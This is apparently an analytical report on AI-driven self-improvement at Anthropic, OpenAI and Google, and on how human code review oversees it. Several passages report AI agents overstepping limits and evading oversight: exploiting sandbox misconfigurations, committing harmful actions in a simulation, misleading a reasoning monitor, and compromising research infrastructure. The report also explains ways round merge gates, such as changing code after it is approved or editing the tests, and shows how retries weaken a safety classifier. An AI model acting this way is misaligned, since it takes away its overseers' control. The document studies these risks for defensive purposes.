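Developers should therefore keep the evaluator and the limits where the agent can't edit them. Telling the agent not to change them isn't enough. In a better design, the agent submits its result to a separate program that keeps its own copy of the tests and returns only a score. Prime Intellect's speedrun worked roughly like this when an agent claimed a record. The sandbox, not the code running inside it, should enforce limits on time, memory and network access.

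Training can reduce the need for these barriers but doesn't yet remove it. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Even the lower rate is far too high for a loop that depends on the agent's restraint.

Someone also has to check that the barriers are in place. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI scientists, discloses that its sandbox was not isolated in 4 of 540 runs. In Anthropic's four incidents, people believed that internet access was off when a misconfiguration had left it on. Anthropic reviewed other recent tests and found no model that had broken through its own sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used. The weak point in these cases was the setup. Trying a forbidden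 connection and a forbidden edit from inside the sandbox before each run, and starting only if both fail, would catch many such errors.

Monitors need protection too, even when an agent can't edit their code, because the agent can partly influence any monitor that relies on its explanations. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. The new live monitors, which can block actions, caught these behaviors reliably.

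Strict separation prevents some useful changes to the evaluator. Evaluators contain bugs, and an agent that may not touch a broken scoring script can't repair it as AIDE²'s agent did. Some loops, such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine, also improve their evaluator on purpose. Both kinds of change can work if the agent only proposes them and something outside its control decides whether to adopt them. For a loop that rewrites its own tests, that decision has to come from a person or from another test that the loop can't rewrite.

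## Anthropic's codebase, where Claude writes most of the changes

An AI company is also an improvement loop, though a slow one that involves many people. Staff and their AI agents change the company's code, the company uses that code to train a new model, and the new model helps with the next changes. At Anthropic, each cycle takes months. The company's best model was Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AIDE² tried 99 versions of its agent in eight days, but none of them changed a frontier model.

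Most of the public figures on Anthropic's loop come from *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 article that also reported the training-speed test and the project on weak supervisors. Anthropic collected the data itself and sells the product the data describe, so its counting method matters. In September, Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators working inside the company would monitor figures of this kind.

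### More than 80% of the merged lines

A change to a company's software usually begins as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that others can check before it is merged into the shared codebase. Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Before Claude Code came out as a research preview in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits.

Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure covers only code merged to production. It is conservative because the system that attributes lines to Claude misses some of them, and because the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person wrote.

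Neither figure separates training code from code for the company's website or internal tools. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cites a TIME estimate that Claude writes 70% to 90% of the code Anthropic uses to develop future models, a figure more relevant to self-improvement.

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code but leads much less of its model research and development. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the share Claude leads at 26% in September. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. In much of the rest, Claude presumably writes code for a task that a person has broken down and is steering.

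### Eight times as many lines per engineer

Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The article's introduction gives the same multiple relative to 2021–2025, but output was already climbing in 2025, so at least one of the two comparisons must be approximate.

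Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. If a model needs 300 lines where a person would have written 100, the count triples but the software does no more than it would have. Anthropic adds that it doesn't reward staff for producing lines, which removes one reason to pad the count but doesn't make the code more concise.

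If output is eight times the 2024 level and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than before, and one Anthropic employee reported writing none for about five months. More likely, much of the remaining 20% is generated code or work by Claude that the attribution system missed.

Some of the extra code does jobs that people would have left undone. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's normal work.

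The volume of code changes has also grown sharply outside the AI companies. GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year, but the world's output of useful software has probably not grown 14-fold.

### What the staff estimate

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI model. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes jobs like the 800 fixes. The median answer was about four times as much. This ratio of research output with AI to output without it is called labor uplift.

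Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

METR had criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, citing the sample size, the framing, the coarse answer options and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

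The March poll had 130 respondents, so the complaint about sample size applies less to it. Calibration is still a problem, because someone who has worked with AI every day for a year has to estimate the difference it makes by imagining a version of their job that no longer exists. METR's experiment with the fine-tuning script avoided this by randomly assigning people different models, but it compared two models rather than AI with no AI.

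Staff may also find it hard to say what they have produced. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything works and nothing they do seems to matter, and other days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing. Anthropic (2025) had already found a similar mix of hope and concern in August 2025, through 53 interviews and a survey of 132 engineers and researchers.

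The poll's fourfold gain is half the rise in lines of code. Progress in the models themselves has sped up even less, to about twice the pace of a year earlier, according to a METR estimate reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The three figures use different baselines, but one would expect this order because code is only one input to research and staff time is only one input to better models.

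### Success on open-ended tasks

Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code does what its staff ask. A Claude model counts each session as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

In one task of this kind, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days.

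A rise of 50 points is too large to dismiss as noise, but the 76% figure depends on a judge from the same model family as the agent. A judge that shares the agent's blind spots will miss some of its mistakes. Anthropic warns that the rate can also shift in the short term when staff ask for different things.

Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, and it interprets this as a sign that the code works. Corrections could have declined because the code improved or because staff read it less carefully. Comparing the later bug rates of sessions with and without corrections would help distinguish these explanations.

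Assessments of whether other engineers can understand the code and build on it are based on staff opinion. Many at Anthropic think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, but not everyone agrees.

### Research judgment at good and bad moments

Implementing a task well is different from knowing which task to do next. Anthropic's test of research judgment, described in the section on training code, included 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour. These came from sessions between January and March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's next step at 64% of these moments. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

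For this comparison, Anthropic chose moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, so another equally good researcher would usually have had a better idea. Mythos Preview's 64% therefore doesn't mean that it has better judgment than the researchers, and Opus 4.5's 51% was poor, since it was no better than a coin toss.

Anthropic added the moments with good choices to check whether the judge simply favors Claude, and the low figure suggests that it doesn't.

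Together, the two results allow a rough estimate of how a model would do over a whole session. Let $b$ be the share of moments at which the researcher is about to choose badly. The model's overall rate of winning is then

$$w = 0.64\,b + 0.20\,(1-b)$$

The model would match the researcher ($w = 0.5$) only if researchers went wrong at about 68% of moments ($b$), and handing it the decisions would help only above that rate. If researchers go wrong at one moment in five, the model wins 29% of the time. These results are only an illustration, because Anthropic reports the 20% figure for its models in general, not for Mythos Preview alone, and both sets of moments leave out the many at which the choice was neither good nor bad.

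When a researcher is going wrong, Mythos Preview often has a better idea, so it could be useful as a second opinion. But the researcher doesn't know at the time that they are going wrong. Someone who accepted every suggestion would lose more good decisions than they gained, and telling the good suggestions from the bad takes the same judgment that the test measures.

Hindsight may also exaggerate the contrast between the two sets. The judge knows that the researcher's good choices worked and the bad ones did not, but nobody tried the model's proposals. A proposal that would have worked equally well can look worse than a step that is known to have worked.

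These problems affect the improvement over time less, because each model was tested on the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% took five months. With 129 moments, the rise is about twice the standard error expected if the two results were independent, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### The automated reviewer

An automated Claude reviewer now also checks proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they merge. Anthropic ran the tool on old changes and found that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website before they reached users.

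All of these bugs had already escaped whatever checks Anthropic used at the time, so catching a third of them is a substantial gain for a tool that requires little human time. If those checks had let through 30 bugs that later caused incidents, the reviewer would have stopped about ten.

Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises, and engineers who see too many warnings start to ignore them. It's also unclear whether the result applies to training code, because the bugs came from a website, where a failure tends to be obvious. A mistake in training code may only make the next model slightly worse, or change its behavior in a way that nobody connects with the edit.

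The more serious doubt is whether the result holds for code that Claude wrote. Anthropic presents the bugs in the old code as mistakes by some of the best engineers in the field, so the test mainly shows that Claude notices things people miss. Claude now writes most of the code that the reviewer reads. If Claude misunderstands how a function behaves when writing code, a reviewer built on the same or a similar model may well misunderstand it in the same way. Repeating the analysis on bugs that Claude introduced would show how much protection the reviewer still provides.

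### OpenAI's use of Codex

OpenAI has described a similar loop. When it announced GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, it said the model had helped build itself, Transformer reports. Presumably early versions helped with later stages of the work, since the finished model didn't exist yet.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

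By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. These figures measure time, not output, since an agent can take much more or much less time than a person to do the same task.

Spending rose even faster. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top 10% used more than $7,000. Willison (2026) notes that the median jumped from roughly $150 in late July and guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the jump could come from a higher price per token rather than more work.

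The number of experiments per researcher also rose, reaching a record in August 2026. OpenAI links this to growing use of Codex but notes that its computing power also grew greatly over the same period. No one can tell from these figures how much each contributed.

OpenAI's data on human help are more informative. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 76%, because Anthropic's judge excludes sessions that needed corrections, while OpenAI counts a task as successful even if someone had to step in. The tasks also differ, so the figures don't show which company's agents need more help.

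OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and by August technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown noticeably. High-level planning was still a minimal share. Counting tokens makes planning look small, since a decision to drop a project fits in a sentence and carrying one out can take millions of tokens. But the small share is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

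Over the summer, OpenAI was still able to stop work on particular models, but most of the computing power this freed went to other research. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August, it further restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Within a week, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads OpenAI analyzed, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

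Less is known about other companies. According to ABC News, Elon Musk said in March that people are "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's Grok models, but his remark can't be compared with measured shares of code or research.

### Who performs each step

The six steps of an improvement loop divide between people and AI in much the same way at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Step | Who mostly performs it | Evidence |
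|---|---|---|
| Choose the goal | People | Both companies say that people choose which problems to work on |
| Propose | Shared | Claude can find its own method for a loosely specified problem, but its next steps rarely beat a researcher's good ones |
| Implement | AI | Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged lines |
| Evaluate | Shared | Claude reviews changes and agents monitor training runs, while people judge the results |
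| Accept | People | Engineers review Claude's code, and this review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic |
| Deploy | People | OpenAI's staff decide whether to scale, pause or release a model |

The loop is therefore not closed, but it meets the two conditions for recursion. Later models inherit the changes through the code that trains them, and those models then write more of the code. Transformer reports that Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger calls recursive self-improvement in this broad sense "a present phenomenon".

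Researchers outside the companies disagree about how much has changed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, pointed to the growing share of research that AI performs and called the pursuit of full autonomy probably the worst idea in human history. Thickstun is right that this kind of help is old, but a rise in AI's share of the code from a few percent to more than 80% in little over a year changes what the people in the loop spend their time on.

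It is much harder to tell whether the gains compound, because each new Claude model also benefits from more computing power, data and staff, and no published figure isolates how much of the improvement comes from code its predecessors wrote. Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if people keep setting the directions, a task it estimates at a single-digit percentage of the work.

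The argument supports a large acceleration better than a compounding one. Suppose setting directions used to take 5% of the time and people still do it at the same speed. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did everything else instantly, the whole process would be 20 times as fast, and further improvements to Claude would add nothing. To go faster, people would have to set directions faster or let Claude set some of them. Anthropic says its staff already have far more new ideas, projects and tools than they can pursue, so they are probably already under pressure to do one or the other.

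## Human approval of code changes as oversight

At Anthropic and OpenAI, people still accept or reject the changes that AI writes at the merge gate, the set of checks a pull request must pass before it joins the shared codebase. Software teams built such gates long before AI agents existed, to catch bugs and keep colleagues informed of one another's work. The gates now also limit what agents can do, because an agent's edits to its own harness or a model's training code must pass the same checks.

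### An edit to retry logic, from pull request to rollback

Suppose an agent maintains its own harness, which retries a failed tool call only once. The agent notices that brief network failures are causing some of its jobs to fail, so it decides to allow five attempts instead of two.

The agent can't make this edit directly. The company builds its products from a copy of the code called the main branch. This branch is protected, which means the hosting service rejects any change made outside a pull request. The agent therefore edits a copy on its own branch and opens a pull request, which contains a description of the change and a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code.

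Automated tests then run on the edited copy. One test might simulate a network that fails four times and check that the fifth attempt succeeds. The service blocks the merge if a required test fails. Even if all the tests pass, a reviewer still has to approve the change, often someone the team listed as an owner of the edited files. The reviewer can also ask for revisions or close the pull request.

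An approved change merges into the main branch but has no effect until a person or an automatic process deploys the new version. A careful team tries the new version on a small share of jobs first and rolls back to the previous one if something goes wrong. A rollback restores the code but doesn't undo what the code did. For example, it doesn't recall a duplicate message the agent sent, and a model trained with faulty code keeps its weights until someone retrains it.

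The strength of the gate depends on its settings. Administrators can often bypass the checks. If an approval stays valid after further edits, an agent can get a harmless version approved and then change it. The tests and the gate's configuration are usually in the same codebase the agent edits, so it can propose changes to them too. A team that relies on the gate for oversight should require a person to approve changes to the tests and configuration, and should not give agents any account that can approve changes or bypass the checks.

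### What the gate lets people do

Requiring human approval lets people refuse a change before it does any harm. It also slows the self-improvement loop. AIDE² produced about 12 rewrites of its agent a day, and if a person had needed to approve each one, the loop could have run no faster than that person reviewed them. The delay gives other people time to notice a problem and object.

Requiring human approval also leaves a record of what changed and who approved it. Sakana AI's researchers could read every change in the archive, which is how they found that agents had removed the markers. But the record is often incomplete. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected agent pull requests from public repositories. The agent's work had visibly failed in 126 of them, 110 were rejected for other reasons, such as a duplicate or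 an abandoned task, and the remaining 117 had no visible reason.

Finally, a named person is responsible for the approval. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used engineering blogs and Reddit threads to build a theory of how agents affect review. One developer they quote argues that review improves when a team bans "the AI did it" as an excuse. This is an opinion, but it is plausible that people read more carefully when they have to answer for the result.

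### What a reviewer can learn from a diff

In the retry example, the diff only changes a 2 to a 5, so the reviewer can see that the edit matches its description and touches nothing else. The reviewer can also easily calculate the benefit. If each attempt fails 20% of the time, independently of the others, the share of calls that fail on every attempt drops from $0.2^2$, or 4%, to $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%.

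The diff doesn't show how the edit interacts with the rest of the harness. Suppose a classifier in another file blocks risky actions and reports each block as an error, and the retry logic treats all errors alike. Suppose also that the classifier lets a certain risky action through 5% of the time, and that its verdicts on repeated attempts are independent. The chance that the action goes through within $n$ attempts is then

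$$1-(1-0.05)^n$$

The safety check's failure rate is 9.8% with two attempts and 22.6% with five. The edit makes the agent more reliable but more than doubles that rate, even though every test passes and the agent may not have intended this. A reviewer would notice the problem only if they knew how the classifier reports a block.

The reason for an edit can also be missing. According to Agarwal and colleagues, developers complain that they have to reconstruct the intent behind AI-written code because no person formed one, and say that the code's polished look makes them less wary. An agent can explain its edit, but the reviewer can't tell from the diff whether the explanation is accurate.

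A pull request that moves a harness to a new model may change the whole agent's behavior, even if the diff shows only a new model name on one line. Reviewers can't evaluate the new weights by reading them, so they have to judge changes like this by running the agent. In the retry example, a test to check that blocked actions are never retried would catch the problem in that edit and in every later one.

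### Who reviews agents' pull requests on public repositories

Outsiders can't see how AI companies review code changes, but researchers can study public projects on GitHub. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted the reviews of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in projects with at least 100 stars.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of those reviewed |
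|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% | – |
| By agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
| By agents and people | 4,034 | 12.0% | 31.1% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% | 10.1% |

People therefore visibly took part in only 15.9% of cases. The true share is higher, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, which Duma and colleagues could not detect. The count also includes pull requests that nobody merged, so it doesn't follow that 61.4% of the agents' merged changes were unreviewed.

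The low figure reflects the projects more than attitudes to AI. In repositories that also had human-written pull requests in the dataset, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. In those repositories, 28.9% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with about 74% in the remaining repositories (calculated from the counts). Many of the remaining repositories may be projects where one person directs an agent and has no colleague to ask, but the data are inconclusive.

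People comment differently on agent-written and human-written code. In the shared repositories, 25.9% of human comments on agent-written code were commands to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written code. A reviewer may give such a command after reading the code carefully, or after only seeing that a test failed. Duma and colleagues also count comments that say only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

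A second agent reviewing code changes adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) had 30 agents built on two Claude models attempt 55 programming tasks. If the agents' failures had been unrelated, a majority would rarely have failed the same task, but a majority failed 23 of the 55. Solving a task is different from spotting a flaw in another agent's solution, so the result doesn't carry over directly to review, but it is still a reason to choose a reviewing agent built on a different model family.

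### More review since 2025, though not always by a second person

The pull requests in Duma and colleagues' dataset predate August 2025. Agarwal and colleagues followed 2,860 public repositories until February 2026 and found that review had become much more common. In May 2025, 34% of the repositories with agent pull requests merged all of them without human review. By February 2026, this had fallen to 13%. Over the same period, the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from more than half to about 12%, slightly below the rate of about 14% for pull requests written by humans.

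The median time to merge agents' changes also rose, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours, while the median for human changes rose from about five hours to eight. Agarwal and colleagues don't establish why review increased. Teams may have had bad experiences with unreviewed changes, or later adopters of agents may be more careful.

Whether the review is independent depends on who counts as the author. On average, 40.1% of a project's merged agent pull requests involved only the developer who had invoked the agent, and another 25.4% also involved someone else. For human pull requests, 48.0% involved a person other than the author. Agents' changes therefore get about half as much independent review as human ones if the developer counts as the author, but more (65.5%) if the agent is the author and the developer is a reviewer.

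A developer's approval of code changes seems to provide only partial oversight of an AI agent. The developer can refuse a change and knows what the agent was asked to do, but also wants the task finished and won't notice a mistake in their own instructions.

Review rates also vary by the kind of change. In projects that merge some changes unreviewed, people did not review 69% of agents' changes to tests, compared with 41% of refactors (rewrites meant to leave behavior unchanged) and 25% of bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide what to review by perceived risk. This is sensible for ordinary software, where a bad test rarely harms a user directly. But in a self-improvement loop the tests are the evaluator, so edits to them deserve the most attention.

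Even when a human comments on an agent's pull request, the review usually leads to no visible change in the code. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged agent pull requests that had human comments. In 288 of them, or 79.1%, they found no sign that a reviewer had requested a revision or edited the code. The code may have been good enough, or the reviewers may have looked at it only briefly. They found signs of reviewer requests or edits in 29 of 49 merged pull requests by GitHub's Copilot but only one of 167 by OpenAI's Codex, perhaps because Codex users correct the work before they open the pull request.

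Later fixes to merged changes give some evidence of how many defects get past the checks before merging. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that repaired an earlier merged one. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged changes and 2.3% of people's had such a fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The real defect rates are higher, since this method finds only defects that someone noticed and repaired in that time.

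A reviewer would have had trouble picking out the faulty changes in advance, because the signals visible at merge time were nearly the same for agents' changes that later needed a fix and for those that did not. The best warning sign was the number of commits in a pull request. Within a repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. In 69.6% of cases, the agent that wrote the faulty change also wrote the repair, which then had to pass the same approval step.

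### Google's figures

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on April 22, 2026, that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the fall of 2025.

The approval requirement alone doesn't show how much people contribute, since approving a change can take one click. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese-language overview of self-improvement research, reports that only 11.9% of Google's pull requests involve very little human interaction. That would be a better indication, but "interaction" could mean steering the agent while it works, reviewing the result, or both, so the figure doesn't measure how much code goes unreviewed.

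The two percentages are also shares of different things, code and pull requests. If AI had also written 75% of the pull requests, at least 63% of all pull requests would be written by AI with more than minimal human involvement, so Google's engineers would still be involved in most of what the AI writes.

### Changes that never reach the gate

A merge gate covers only changes to the files it protects, but an agent can also change its behavior through text it writes while running. For example, a note in Claude Code's memory file such as "skip the slow tests in this project" can change every later session without a pull request. Some agents also revise their own prompts, or write small tools during a job and keep them for the next one. The harness handles these notes, prompts and tools as data, but they can have the same effect as an edit to its code.

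Experimental code is usually exempt as well. A loop like Karpathy's discards nearly all the versions it tries, so a team gains little by having someone approve each one. But experiments determine which ideas reach production. If an experiment has a faulty evaluator, a reviewer may later approve a clean, correct implementation of a method that doesn't work. The reviewer could notice the problem only if the pull request included the experiment's code and results.

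Agarwal and colleagues describe a policy of sending only material changes to a human reviewer and letting automated checks clear the routine ones. This saves reviewers' time for the changes that need it, which will matter more as agents write more code. But someone must decide in advance which changes are material, and the edit to the retry logic would probably have counted as routine.

### Reassessing an agent when its harness changes

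AI companies also run safety assessments before releasing a model, and these already test models in capable harnesses. However, according to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the companies' safety frameworks schedule new assessments mainly after training events, such as a finished round of post-training or a large increase in computing power. A harness can change a great deal between these events, and each edit may pass code review without anyone asking what the agent can now do.

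Their paper, which calls the harness a scaffold and the trained model a checkpoint, argues that assessments should follow changes to either one. The argument starts from a simple fact about repeated revision. Let $V(z_0)$ be the quality of the first draft, $\eta_t$ the gain in round $t$, and $B$ the highest quality the agent can reach. Then the gains can never add up to more than the room that was left:

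$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t \le B - V(z_0)$$

If a draft starts at 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, future gains can total at most 0.3, so they must shrink toward zero. The agent can avoid this only if the ceiling rises, which requires the set of changes it can reach to keep growing.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a harness rewrite can enlarge the set of reachable changes while the weights stay the same, and that the weights impose some final ceiling that no harness can exceed. Under these assumptions, frozen weights guarantee an eventual limit but not steady behavior before the agent reaches it. In their example, an agent writes a script for running tests in isolation and keeps it. Without retraining, it can then make fixes in later rounds that it previously had no way to check.

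The mathematics is sound, but the case for reassessment depends mainly on the first assumption, which is a factual claim about what harnesses can do. Most benchmarks have a maximum score, so gains on them must shrink even if the harness keeps expanding what the agent can do. Shrinking gains therefore don't prove that an agent's abilities are fixed. The final ceiling is little reassurance either, because nobody knows where it is.

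The evidence from the loops described earlier is mixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² both raised a fixed model's scores considerably. But a higher score can also mean that an agent more reliably solves tasks it could already solve with luck. In the experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, retrying tasks with an unchanged harness worked at least as well as harness evolution, so there was no sign that harness evolution let the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

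Coverage, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts, separates the two explanations. If $p_i$ is the chance of solving task $i$ in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the expected coverage over $N$ tasks is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1-(1-p_i)^k\Big)$$

Suppose a new harness raises $p_i$ from 10% to 30%. This triples the success rate on a single attempt but makes almost no difference over 50 attempts, because the agent would almost certainly succeed with either harness. If the new harness instead raises $p_i$ from zero to 10%, the agent can solve a task that no number of attempts would have solved before.

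Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment based on this measure. It would run the same model in four harnesses: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that can write tools during a run and keep them. All four would face the same tasks and complete every round, even after a success, so that easy tasks don't drop out and leave a harder set for later rounds.

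If harnesses can extend an agent's reach, coverage should plateau higher with each added ability, and the plateau should rise during a run only in the fourth harness. If coverage is the same in all four, checking the model alone would miss nothing in these cases. The gains per round might also shrink in the same way in every harness. This would resemble ordinary editing, since Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found a similar decline in the size of successive changes in 9,395 programming sessions from before AI tools.

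Companies can act on the risk before the result is known, but a full assessment after every harness edit would be impractical because a loop like AIDE² would require a dozen a day. An easier option is to run each new harness release many times on a fixed set of hard tasks. Companies would do a full assessment if the agent solved tasks that no earlier release had ever solved, or if an edit let it write and keep its own tools.

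## How oversight could weaken as AI does more of the work

A company can require a person to approve every change and still lose oversight, because the rule doesn't ensure that the person has time to read the change or knows enough to judge it. As agents write more of the code, it becomes harder for people to find that time and maintain that knowledge. AI reviewers can do part of the review, but they have weaknesses of their own.

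### More code than people can read

Anthropic says human review became "a new bottleneck" as its staff merged more code. Suppose ten engineers together merge 2,000 lines a day and review one another's work at 300 lines an hour, a rate assumed here for illustration. The reviews take 6.7 hours, or 40 minutes per engineer. If output grows eightfold, as it did per engineer at Anthropic, each engineer needs 5.3 hours a day for review. At twelve times the output, review would fill an eight-hour day. Engineers who still spend only 40 minutes on review after an eightfold increase can read one line in eight, or skim everything at 40 lines a minute.

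A long review queue slows a team down, but it doesn't weaken oversight unless the team responds by reading less, and it isn't clear that most teams do. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers in which the time spent reviewing each pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. The increase suggests that reviewers were still reading the changes, although the pull requests may also have grown.

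Reading speed isn't fixed either, since some changes are much easier to review than others. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience. Most did not object to AI-written changes as such. They wanted a limited scope, a reason that fits the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person to answer questions and maintain the code. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them. A company can require its agents to prepare changes this way, but that is unlikely to make reviewers eight times as fast.

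### Approval as a habit

People who review each change may still stop paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favorable view of AI.

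The effect can be large even among professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong.

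Other studies found less reliance on AI. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgment. Automation bias therefore depends on the task and the people, and medical results don't show how strong it is in code review.

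Anthropic has more direct evidence from Claude Code, which in its manual mode asks for permission before it runs commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so approving nearly all of them could be correct. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they look more closely at requests that are rarer and more informative about the work.

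To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, regardless of session length.

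The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the human check added almost nothing here. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

The study probably underestimates careful users, because its testers worked in an artificial environment where a destructive command could not harm anything they owned. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

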